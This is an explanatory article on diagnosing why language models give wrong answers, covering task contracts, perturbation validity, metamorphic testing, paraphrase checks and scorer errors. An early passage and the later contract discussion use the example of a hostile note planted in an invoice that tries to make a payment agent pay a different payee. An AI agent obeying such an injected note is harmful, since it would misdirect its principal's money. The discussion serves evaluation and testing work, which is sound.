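# Diagnosing why a language model fails a prompt

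## The possible explanations for a wrong answer

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and writes a continuation, one fragment at a time. People use it by giving it a text that calls for an answer, known as a prompt. Sometimes the answer is wrong, even if the model answered correctly before someone reworded a line of the prompt. Diagnosing the failure means finding its cause, because different causes need very different remedies. A vague instruction needs rewriting, whereas a model that cannot do the arithmetic needs a calculator or has to be replaced by a newer model. Someone who confuses the two may keep rewording a prompt when no wording will work, or give up on a model that lacked one sentence of instruction.

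### The parts of a prompt

The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. It normally contains an instruction, which states what to do, and an item, which is the specific case to solve. Many prompts also contain demonstrations (examples that pair an input with its answer) and context, such as documents or earlier messages. The context may include a distractor, which is text irrelevant to the correct answer. A scorer, which can be a person, a program or another model, then marks the model's output right or wrong.

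Most of the evidence in a diagnosis comes from perturbations, which are deliberate changes to a prompt made to see whether and how the output changes. The result is evidence about the original task only if the change leaves that task the same. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, give the example of a software agent that pays invoices. If a hostile note in the invoice tells the agent to pay somebody else, the correct payee is still the same, and a wrong payment is the agent's failure. If the tester changes the payee on the invoice itself, the task has changed, and paying the new payee is not a failure. They propose a task contract, a written statement of the facts that define the task, the edits allowed and what counts as finishing. Anything that must stay the same for the task to keep its meaning, such as the payee, is called an invariant.

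### One wrong total

The following case is constructed. A firm uses a language model to audit shop orders. For each order the model has to work out the amount due from the item lines: sum the items, subtract any discount, add tax. A clerk then checks the result against the figure the seller printed. The instruction is a single sentence, "Give the total for this order." Two demonstrations follow it, both of untaxed orders without a discount. The context also holds an older order from the same customer, which came to 100.00. The order under audit lists goods for 100.00, takes 10% off, takes another 10% off the reduced price, and adds 25% tax, so the amount due is

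100.00 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 1.25 = 101.25.

The model answers 100.00. Its answers in earlier batches were nearly always right, but the text of each order then included the seller's printed figure. Somebody has since removed that figure, which was sensible because a check is not very useful if the text given to the model includes the number being checked.

The instruction may be underspecified, meaning that it omits a requirement and so several inconsistent outputs all satisfy it. For example, "total" can mean the price of the goods before discounts and tax, and the goods cost exactly 100.00. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models can often guess the ones a prompt leaves out, but they do so inconsistently, and their guesses are more likely to become wrong when the developer updates the model. A run of good answers is therefore weak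 evidence that an instruction was clear. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) studied failures in multi-step AI agents and found that the dominant kinds, including skipped verification and wrong output format, all resulted from prompts that didn't fully specify the expected behaviour.

The demonstrations may instead have taught the wrong rule. Neither contains a discount or tax, so in both the amount due equals the sum of the item lines. "Add up the lines" fits these examples as well as the intended rule does, and on the new order it gives 100.00.

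The model may also have taken the number from the older order, whose amount was 100.00. *METER*, a test of causal reasoning over short texts, reports many errors of this kind. When asked what caused a car crash, models chose the fact that the car was on Main Street instead of the failed brakes. According to *METER* (2026), irrelevant facts account for 55.41% of the errors in finding causes for one small model, Qwen3-4B, and 45.56% for Gemini3-Flash. These percentages are based on what the wrong answers look like, though. To find out whether the mention of Main Street caused the error, one would have to delete it and see whether the model then chose the brakes.

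A missing capability could produce the same number. Suppose the model cannot combine two discounts correctly and adds the percentages instead. It would take 20% off to get 80.00, then add the tax to get exactly 100.00.

The last of the five explanations is that the model used to copy the printed figure. Copying was a shortcut, a way to get the correct answer without using the ability the task should test. Without the figure, the model has to calculate, perhaps for the first time, and its answer is rough. Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic in a similar way. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recounts that his owner was unconsciously giving him cues to the right answer. Hans could not answer when he could not see the human face, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey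 of the same problem in machine learning. The firm unintentionally ran a similar test on its model when the figure was removed. A lost shortcut explains why the earlier answers were right, but not why this one is wrong. Something else must be stopping the calculation from succeeding. Under this explanation, the model already had that weakness before the figure disappeared.

A faulty scorer can also mark an answer wrong even when the model handled the prompt correctly. For example, the model may write "101.25 (goods before discounts and tax: 100.00)" and the scoring program may keep only the last number, 100.00. The scorer may also enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a study of how models rank conflicting instructions, counts a failure as fair only if the visible instruction clearly states or directly entails the requirement that the output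 violated.

The other possible explanation is chance. Language models commonly choose each fragment of text partly at random, so the same prompt can give 101.25 nine times and 100.00 the tenth. Researchers often neglect this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

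### Competence and performance

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists have distinguished a system's competence, which is what it knows, from its performance, which is what it does. "The model got this order wrong" is a claim about performance, while "the model cannot combine discounts" is a claim about competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate the verb. An English speaker who cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin, however, lacks the necessary knowledge, so rest or quiet would not help.

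"Knowledge" is an awkward word to use of a program. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids it by distinguishing performance from competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence by panicking. For language models, competence is usually called capability, meaning what the model can do under suitable conditions, as opposed to what it did on one prompt. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a capability through better prompts, tools, more attempts or further training.

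It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks an ability or fails at something else the task requires, as a dispute described by Millière and Rathkopf shows. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models match or beat the average person at letter-string analogies (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that they lack a general competence in analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzle requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a programming tool. Both sides accept that performance dropped, but both explanations predict the drop, so it can't show which is right. Testing the models on a version of the puzzle that doesn't require counting might settle the question.

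Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, report a starker case. After a further round of training, their model's score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, fell by 46.82% to 25.14. It looked like a loss of reasoning. On inspection, the model was frequently giving the correct answer and then carrying on writing, because the extra training had left out the signal that teaches a model to stop. When they restored the signal and changed nothing in the data, the score rose to 66.44, above where it had started. They write a benchmark score as

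s = M(D, π, δ, ρ, f) + ε,

where M is the whole evaluation procedure, D the set of test items, π the way of prompting, δ the method of choosing each output fragment, ρ the rule for extracting and marking the answer, f the model and ε noise. A change in any of these can move s. And f holds more than the ability under test: the fault in this case did sit in the model, just not in its reasoning.

The distinction can also become an excuse, since one can always claim that conditions were not ideal. Researchers can check such a claim by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the failure persists, as two animal cases show. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects, because they failed to find a reward that an experimenter had moved inside a container. Voudouris and colleagues write that the container distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead, and that other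 measures suggest they have the ability. Firestone describes a case with the opposite result. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, which might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Unlike the dogs' failure, his persisted after the obstacle was removed, so a missing competence is the more believable explanation for it.

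### Why a changed output fits several causes

Suppose the auditor puts the printed figure back and the model now answers 101.25. Copying is the most obvious of several possible explanations. The figure's label, "Total incl. tax", may have clarified what "total" means. The figure may also have competed with the 100.00 from the older order, or helped the model catch a mistake in the discounts. Or the model might have answered correctly on a second run even without the figure.

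Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, puts the general point with a simple measure. The effect of an intervention is

Δ = average error without the intervention − average error with it.

A positive Δ shows that the intervention reduces error, but not that its target is the only root cause. The parts of the process interact, and an early change alters everything after it, including when that change is a prompt edit, which is about the earliest change possible.

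To learn from an edit, the auditor needs to know what result to expect under each rival explanation. The auditor can try five edits. The first four are to clarify the instruction by replacing "the total" with "the amount the customer has to pay", to add an informative demonstration (a solved order with one discount and tax), to delete the older order, and to isolate the hard step by asking only for the price after both discounts, which is 81.00. The fifth tests for copying. The auditor goes back to earlier orders that had at most one discount and that the model got right, and deletes the printed figure but keeps its label, so that the prompts differ only in the suspected feature. The table gives the results expected if each cause acts alone.

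| Cause | Clarify the instruction | Add an informative demonstration | Delete the older order | Ask only for the discounted price | Delete the printed figure from earlier orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | Correct | Correct | Still 100.00 | 81.00 | Answers stay correct |
| Misleading demonstrations | Uncertain: the instruction may or may not override them | Correct | Still 100.00 | 81.00 | Answers stay correct |
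| Distractor | Probably still 100.00 | Probably still 100.00 | Correct | 81.00 | Answers stay correct |
| Missing capability | Still wrong | Still wrong | Still wrong | 80.00 | Answers stay correct |
| Lost shortcut | Probably still wrong | Probably still wrong | Still wrong | Uncertain | Answers turn wrong |
| Faulty scorer | Right answer, marked wrong | Right answer, marked wrong | Right answer, marked wrong | Depends on how the scorer reads the new output | Answers stay correct |
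| Chance | Correct as often as without the edit | Correct as often as without the edit | Correct as often as without the edit | Usually 81.00 | A few turn wrong, as on any rerun |

If the instruction is unclear or the old demonstrations are misleading, the new demonstration should correct the answer, because a solved order with tax and a discount shows both what "total" means and how to handle a discount. A correct answer would therefore count against the distractor and the missing capability, but it would not distinguish between the instruction and the old demonstrations. Removing the two old demonstrations without adding anything could distinguish between them. The answer should change to 101.25 if the model learned the wrong rule from those demonstrations, and stay at 100.00 if the problem is the word "total". A wrong answer can also help with the diagnosis. For example, if the clarified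 instruction produced 125.00, the model would seem to be adding tax now but still ignoring the discounts.

The rule for the whole method is that a test supports a cause only where rival causes predict a different result. Statisticians have a version of it in the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking stated in 1965. In the paraphrase of Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, data support one hypothesis over another whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. For a result R and causes A and B, that means

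P(R | A) / P(R | B) > 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new demonstration would succeed 90% of the time whether the fault was an unclear instruction or misleading demonstrations. The ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so a success doesn't help to choose between them. Now suppose the auditor deletes the older order and the model answers correctly. This had a probability of 0.9 if the distractor caused the error, and 0.3 by chance if the unedited prompt gets a correct answer 30% of the time anyway. One success favours the distractor over chance by 3 to 1, and five successes in five independent runs favour it by 3⁵, or 243 to 1. Hacking himself later objected that the ratio does not measure strength of evidence on a common scale, so a ratio of 3 in this audit need not represent the same strength of evidence as a ratio of 3 in another application.

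The practice behind the rule is older than language models. In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) recommended writing down the alternative hypotheses, devising an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, running it cleanly, and repeating the process with the hypotheses that remain. He warned that "Any conclusion that is not an exclusion is insecure". The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2019) sets a similar minimum in *Severe Testing*, where she holds that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people retain it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it. Rewording a prompt until the answer is right and then blaming the original wording fails that standard, because the procedure could not have led to any other conclusion.

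Ruling out explanations is harder when two causes act together. The older order might mislead the model only because "total" is vague. Either clarifying the instruction or deleting the order would then fix the answer, and a table built for single causes would indicate both. This situation calls for a crossed design, an experiment that tests every combination of the edits to measure their separate and joint effects.

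## Stating the task and checking that a changed prompt still asks the same thing

The five edits to the shop order are informative only if the auditor knows what each one does to the task. If someone tidies the order by replacing the two successive discounts of 10% with "takes 20% off", the amount due becomes 100.00 × 0.80 × 1.25 = 100.00, which was a wrong answer to the original order. An auditor who still marks against 101.25 will wrongly record a second failure when the model gives that answer again. To avoid this, the auditor should write the task contract and check every edit against it before running the model.

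### What goes into a task contract

The contracts that Shahriyar and colleagues propose define a task by three things. Protected facts are values that must not change, such as the amount and currency of an invoice. Protected relations are the links between things, such as which payee the invoice names. The authorized outcome is what counts as finishing: payee A receives that amount. Write z for the original task with its data, z′ for the edited version, and P, R and Q for the facts, relations and outcome. The edit keeps the same task when

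SameTask(z, z′) ⇔ P(z′) = P(z) and R(z′) = R(z) and Q(z′) ≡ Q(z).

The sign ≡ means that both versions accept the same results, even if they describe them differently.

An edit can keep the task and still make a useless test, for example by leaving the task impossible to complete. Validity therefore takes four checks:

Valid(z → z′) = K and L and SameTask and F.

K requires the edited version to be well-formed, and L requires the contract to allow that kind of edit. F requires feasibility, meaning that at least one accepted way of doing the task still reaches the original outcome.

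In the invoice example, adding a hostile note to the note field passes all four checks. Deleting a required field fails K, and writing an instruction into a field that may not be edited fails L. Changing the payee from A to B fails SameTask. Disabling every approved payment route fails F, but disabling only the main route passes F if the contract allows a backup, because only the plan has changed. These results apply to the test, not to the model's behaviour.

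For the shop order, a contract might look like this:

- **Protected facts:** goods for 100.00, two discounts of 10%, tax at 25%.
- **Protected relations:** the second discount applies to the reduced price, the tax applies to what remains, and all these figures belong to the order under audit.
- **Authorized outcome:** the amount the customer owes, 101.25, as a number with two decimals.
- **Allowed edits:** the wording of the instruction, the demonstrations and the older order.
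- **Accepted method:** calculation from the item lines.

Replacing "the total" with "the amount the customer has to pay" is a valid edit only because the contract specifies that the firm wanted the amount due all along. If the firm had wanted the price of the goods, the same edit would have changed the task. Adding a demonstration and deleting the older order are also valid. Asking only for the discounted price fails SameTask because the correct answer becomes 81.00, but it is still a useful test of one step if the auditor marks the response against 81.00. Restoring the seller's printed figure doesn't change the correct answer, but the contract doesn't allow it because the model could then copy it.

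### Why a small edit can be a different task

Many evaluations skip the contract and accept any edit whose embedding is within a set distance of the original text's embedding. An embedding turns a text into numbers so that similar texts lie near each other.

Shahriyar and colleagues compared this rule with their contracts on 64 test tasks involving email, payments, calendars and access control. Each task had 28 versions: the original, 13 harmless edits, ten hostile notes, two substitutions that changed the task and two deletions that broke the record. Four models ran all 1,792 versions under each of two prompts, giving 14,336 stored runs. The researchers then scored the same runs under each validity rule, so any difference in the scores came from the rule.

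They set each threshold to admit 95% of the harmless edits in a separate set of tasks. With a distance that compares texts fragment by fragment, the thresholds for four embedding models admitted 75–100% of the task-changing edits and rejected 24–45% of the valid hostile notes. This happened because adding a sentence can increase the distance a lot, while replacing one payee's name with another may barely increase it. Tightening the threshold didn't help. For one embedding model, a stricter setting rejected all 640 valid notes and still admitted 32 of the 128 substitutions.

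The number of tasks a model appeared to fail depended on the rule for accepting changed prompts. Under a threshold based on another common distance, Mistral-7B appeared to fail on all 64 tasks. When the researchers also required validity, it failed on 26. In the other 38, every failure counted under the threshold came from a version that had changed the task. Under the contract alone, with no threshold, it failed on 48, because the threshold had also excluded valid tests. The models are small and the tasks were purpose-built, so these counts don't show how often such errors occur elsewhere, but they do show that the distance between two prompts is not a reliable test of whether they ask the same thing.

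Replaying a saved solution is no better. In a separate set of 96 small cases, the saved solution worked on only 32 of the 64 valid cases, because the others needed the backup route. It also worked on 16 invalid cases, where the edit had changed what counted as success by adding another acceptable recipient.

### Three kinds of expected result

For each edit, the tester also has to write down what should happen to the answer. It may stay the same, change in a known way, or become undetermined because the prompt no longer contains enough information to determine it. For example, the original prompt might be "A shop takes 10% off a lamp priced at 80.00, then adds 5.00 for delivery. How much does the customer pay?" The answer is 80.00 × 0.90 + 5.00 = 77.00.

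| Edit | Edited problem | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword | A lamp costs 80.00. The shop cuts the price by 10% and then charges 5.00 for delivery. What does the customer pay? | Stays at 77.00 |
| Swap the two steps | A shop adds 5.00 for delivery to a lamp priced at 80.00, then takes 10% off the sum. How much does the customer pay? | Changes to 76.50 |
| Remove a value | A shop takes 10% off a lamp priced at 80.00, then adds a delivery charge. How much does the customer pay? | Undetermined: 72.00 plus an unknown charge |

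A model that answers 77.00 every time is perfectly stable and gets two of the three wrong.

Testing by expected relations comes from software engineering. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) wanted to find faults in programs whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. The answer is hard to confirm in a large network, but a tester can run the program again with the endpoints swapped. If the distance differs, the program has a fault. This works only if every link runs in both directions. With one-way links, a correct program could give two different distances, and the tester would report a fault that doesn't exist.

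Testers now call such an expectation a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Here f is the system under test, the x's are related inputs, Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is the relation that must hold between the outputs whenever Rᵢ holds. For rewording, Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ is "the answers are equal". If the edit has changed the meaning, Rᵢ is false, and unequal answers don't show that the system failed.

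An edit can satisfy a relation for one kind of output and break it for another. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, illustrates metamorphic testing by changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should not change the label "positive". But if the model grades sentiment on a scale, a stronger word may correctly raise the grade, as Cho and colleagues point out for "great" and "superb". This is one reason to state the form of the answer in the contract.

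*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language models with a checklist of behavioural tests. Its invariance tests make an edit that should not change the answer, such as changing the city in a tweet about an airline. Its directional tests make an edit whose effect has a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." must not make the predicted sentiment more positive. One commercial system failed 20.8% of the tests that changed a location and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase. Neither kind of test needs an answer key. For the lamp, a directional test would check that a larger discount never raises the price.

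*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced contrast sets, which consist mostly of edits that change the correct answer. For instance, an expert changes "two dogs" to "three dogs" in the description of a picture, making a true statement false. Models scored up to 25% lower on these sets than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's outputs while writing the edits, because that biases the set towards that model's weaknesses. They also warn that a contrast set can reveal a fault but can't confirm that a model is sound, since nobody can label every nearby input.

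Edits that make the answer undetermined need more care in scoring. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), a benchmark of incomplete problems, separates a missing goal from a missing premise. "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute" without a question lacks a goal. A question about the bicycle's speed that never gives the 20 feet per minute lacks a premise, and any number of answers would fit. A tester can also remove a qualifier or the relationship between two quantities, as *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) does among other edits. *RealFin* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, notes that if the old answer key is kept, a model that guesses the old answer gets credit for a conclusion that the remaining premises don't support. For the lamp without its delivery charge, 77.00 should count as wrong.

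When the model can ask questions, a changed prompt can also leave out information the task needs. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) removes information from realistic office tasks and lets a simulated user supply it on request. In one case about a company acquisition, the prompt loses a valuation multiple. The correct result is still 5,871.6 million dollars, but the model has to ask for the multiple to reach it. The deletion passes the feasibility check in the validity formula only because the contract allows asking as part of the method. Before any run, a separate model checks that the edit changed a single part of the input and preserved the goal, and that the edited task can run and has a solution.

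### How often a broken relation is a false alarm

The largest count comes from Cho and colleagues, who searched 1,024 papers and catalogued 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. They implemented 36 of them and ran about 561,000 test groups on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. Each group contained an input and one or more edited versions of it. The tasks were question answering, sentiment analysis, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying how two entities are related. The expected relation failed in 18% of groups on average, but the rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation.

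They then read 967 of the violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. Multiplying 18% by 62% wouldn't give an overall fault rate, because the hand-checked sample drew equally on every combination of model, task and relation. The most common cause of a false alarm was an edit that changed too much or too little. For example, a routine meant to add a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. The second most common cause was faulty comparison of the outputs. The program that judged whether two answers matched often missed that both said the answer was unknown, and it treated "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when the question was how Charles I and Charles II were related. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the testing tool, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%,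 depending on the relation and task. The tool can attach conditions to a relation and mark as invalid any test group that doesn't meet them.

Rerunning the test doesn't expose a bad edit. Cho and colleagues repeated the failing groups until each had ten runs. Of the false alarms caused by a faulty edit, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of real faults. Ten failures out of ten are therefore evidence for a faulty edit over a real fault, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, though real faults were more common to begin with. This makes sense because a question whose meaning has changed keeps the new meaning on every run. A relation can also hold when the model is wrong, as in the roughly 27% of groups where the outputs agreed as expected but the answer to the original input was incorrect.

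### Edits a model should ignore and edits it should obey

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tried to separate good stability from bad. They took 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and edited each one in up to ten cumulative steps. One series of edits deleted a tenth of the text at a time. Another changed a single pivotal word, such as "max" to "min". A third replaced an ordinary term with technical jargon, so that "characters" became "graphemes" or "phonemes". Six models from mid-2025 wrote 11,853 programs, which the researchers ran against the original tests, so a pass meant that the model had solved the original problem.

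After deletions, 85% of the programs still passed. After a changed word, 54% failed the old tests, as they should have, and 46% still passed. With jargon, 56% passed. When the researchers replaced the function name in the starter code with the neutral name "solved", the median pass rate fell to 65% after deletions and from 46% to 34% after changed words. So the models had been using the name to work out what the problem was. A contract has to cover every place where the prompt states the task, including a function name. If the text is edited to ask for a minimum but the function name still refers to a maximum, the result is a contradictory prompt rather than a new task.

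How to interpret the results also depends on what the models should have done. Ismailov and Asanova describe the deletions as harmless noise in one place and as a case where models ought to fail in another. Either can be right, depending on what was deleted. Deleting a courtesy phrase doesn't change the answer, but deleting the only mention of a limit leaves it undetermined, and the study didn't separate these cases. The models also couldn't ask for the missing text, because the prompt required code. The amount deleted is uncertain too. The paper reports 90% of the prompt, but its method section describes removing a tenth of the remaining text ten times, which would delete about 65%.

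The 54% figure for changed words is unreliable for two reasons. A program that fails the old tests may solve the new problem or may be broken, and 8–15% of programs failed even on the unedited problems. The researchers also acknowledge that some edited problems may still have agreed with the old tests, in which case a correct new solution would have been counted as a failure to adapt. Writing new tests for each edited problem would have resolved both issues. The safest conclusion is that these models often solved a familiar problem instead of the one they were given, but how often is uncertain.

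### What paraphrasing tends to break

A paraphrase can be fluent and still change the meaning of a prompt. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) inspected 50 paraphrases from each of three models and found that 94–100% were fluent, but the share that kept the meaning was 96%, 78% and 62% for the three models. The table shows five invariants that a rewording can easily break.

| Invariant | Original | Faulty paraphrase | What changed |
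|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | Buy at least three lamps | Buy three lamps | Four lamps no longer clearly qualify |
| Unit | A parcel of 2.5 kg | A parcel of 250 g | The weight is a tenth of what it was |
| Scope | 10% off every lamp in the sale | 10% off every lamp | Lamps outside the sale now qualify |
| Reference | The lamp has a shade, and the lamp costs 80.00 | The lamp has a shade, which costs 80.00 | The price now belongs to the shade |
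| Output format | Give the amount to the cent | Give the amount | "77" is now as good as "77.00" |

Rewording logical connectives is particularly risky. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, audited 15 machine-written paraphrases that changed a connective, for example from "if and only if" to "exactly when", and found that 47% had changed the meaning. They also found four wrong paraphrases among 129 groups in MathCheck, a published benchmark. Removing those four moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

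A lost restriction on scope is harder to notice because the shortened statement may still be true. *Objects Without Morphisms* (2026) reports that, in a test of one model, Claude Opus 5, a restriction survived in 6 of 12 rewrites where dropping it would have made the statement false, but in only 1 of 8 where the wider statement would still have been true of other objects. The samples are small, but they suggest that checking whether a paraphrase is true is a poor test of whether it keeps the original meaning.

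Unit changes are safe if a program calculates them. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) generated problems with exact arithmetic and converted the units exactly. The right answer could not have shifted, so a tester can blame the model for wrong answers with some confidence. One model, Mistral Small 4, got only 69.9% of the converted problems right, and 265 of its errors were off by an exact power of ten.

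### Ways to check an edit

The easiest check is to compare the numbers mechanically. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) rejected any paraphrase whose numbers didn't match the original's. In the table above, this check would catch the wrong weight but miss the other four errors. It would also reject a correct conversion from 2.5 kg to 2,500 g.

A human reviewer can catch all five, especially with the contract at hand. It helps if the reviewer first reads the edited prompt alone, writes down each protected fact and relation and the answer the prompt asks for, and then compares these notes with the contract. Someone who reads both versions side by side already knows what the paraphrase is supposed to mean and may supply missing details without noticing.

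Using a model as the reviewer is faster but less certain. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, had Llama 3.3 70B judge whether 313 pairs of texts had the same meaning. The model said yes for all the pairs with changed formatting and for 74% of those with word-level changes such as typos and synonyms. It said yes for only 15% of the control pairs, which Tran had deliberately edited to change the content, so it can distinguish these from edits meant to keep the meaning. But it also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which seems unlikely to ask for the name of a city.

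A solver gives a firmer answer when the task reduces to formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes the method. The tester turns both versions into formulas φ and ψ and has the solver search for values that make

not (φ = ψ)

true. If none exist, the formulas are equivalent. If some do, the solver can return them as a counterexample. For the lamp, with price p and delivery charge d, the original is 0.9p + d and the version with the steps swapped is 0.9(p + d). They differ at p = 80.00 and d = 5.00, where they give 77.00 and 76.50.

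The solver compares formulas, though, so somebody still has to translate the text into them. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrote school and competition maths problems and kept only those whose new answers had a proof that the proof checker Lean accepted. Three earlier rewriting methods produced correct answers for 80–95% of problems. All the answers that RePro kept were correct, but it kept only 59% of the problems in MATH, the harder of its two collections. The translation from English to Lean still depends on a model's judgment, repeated three times, and the researchers describe this check as screening, not proof.

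Logical equivalence can also be too loose a test. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that any two provable statements are equivalent because both are true, so "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" would pass as paraphrases. The lamp formulas avoid this problem because they contain variables, and the solver compares them at every value.

Back-translation can check an edited prompt without formulas. The tester translates the edited prompt into another language and back, or asks someone to reconstruct the original request from the edited text alone, then compares the result with the original. A difference is a reason to look closer, but agreement is weaker evidence because a translator who recognises a familiar problem may put back a condition that the edit had dropped. The LeetCode results suggest that language models tend to do this too.

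Thomas and Thomas flag a paraphrase for inspection if at least six of nine models answer the original correctly but get the paraphrase wrong. The method costs less than $10 and found the MathCheck errors. However, it would also flag a valid rewording that is hard for most models, so a person still has to read the flagged paraphrases.

### When the task is open to interpretation

None of these checks can establish that the contract describes the right task. Shahriyar and colleagues judged the same 192 edited cases under three contracts. They found 64 cases valid when the contract allowed only the main route to the outcome, 80 when it also allowed the backup route, and 128 when it deliberately left out who received the payment or report. The third contract is plainly bad, but the choice between the first two depends on what the organisation permits, and no experiment on a model can settle it.

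The same goes for "total" in the shop order. If half the firm's staff would read it as the price of the goods, the contract can record that the firm wants the amount due, but that doesn't mean the model should have read it that way, because the model received only the prompt. A requirement that appears only in the contract is therefore evidence that the instruction was unclear, and a test that enforces it may even contradict the prompt.

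Open-ended tasks make this harder, as Shahriyar and colleagues acknowledge. A request to answer a customer's complaint tactfully has no single correct outcome, and reasonable people will disagree about which edits leave it unchanged. The tester can have several people write contracts independently and then compare them. They will probably agree that the customer's name, the refund and the deadline must stay the same, so the tester can keep those fixed. Where they disagree about tone or length, the tester can either add the missing requirement to the prompt, which creates a new task with its own contract, or accept every reading that the prompt allows.

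## Ruling out scoring errors and random variation

Once the auditor has a contract and valid edits, they can count how many orders the model gets right with and without each edit. A scoring error or chance can change that count even if the edit has no effect on the model. The auditor rules out both before considering any theory about the model because every later test relies on the same counts. Checking the scorer also takes little work. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, point out that rescoring stored outputs under a different rule isolates the effect of that rule exactly, since the outputs stay fixed.

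Scoring errors can make a prompt seem to help when it has no measurable effect. *PlotPick* (2026), which describes a tool for reading numbers off scientific charts, first reported that a detailed prompt raised scores by 1 to 3 points. After the tool's developers corrected some wrongly scored results, the detailed prompt scored 0.5 points lower for one model and 0.4 lower for another, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

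### Sensitivity that the scorer created

Automatic scorers often work in one of two ways. Some search the output for an answer in a fixed format and miss it if the model writes it another way. Others use answer-likelihood scoring, which picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text, instead of reading a written answer. The probabilities can change when the options are labeled with numbers instead of letters, even if the model would have written the same choice.

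*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) tested how much reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring method. The study ran 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, which varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format. It compared the usual scorers with a model judge, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's response and decided whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under answer-likelihood scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates. The standard deviation was 0.28 under that method and 0.005 under the judge.

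The switch changed both the scoring method and what was scored, because the judge marked written responses while the older method used probabilities. The result shows that most of the earlier spread was absent from the model's written responses, but not that judges mark better than rules do. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based scorer recognised equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

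Hua and colleagues also had three students mark 600 answers per benchmark, from one model answering 50 questions under all 12 templates. The judge agreed closely with the students' majority verdicts overall, though less so on questions about long stories. But the finding has limits, because only 73% of questions received the same mark from the students under every template. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did, so for 24 of the 50 questions at least one template changed whether Gemma-2 was right. Average accuracy can still stay level because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

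High consistency isn't always reassuring. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-4.1-mini got the same mark throughout on 88% of questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports its accuracy on SimpleQA as 15.7%, so the model was probably wrong every time on most of those questions.

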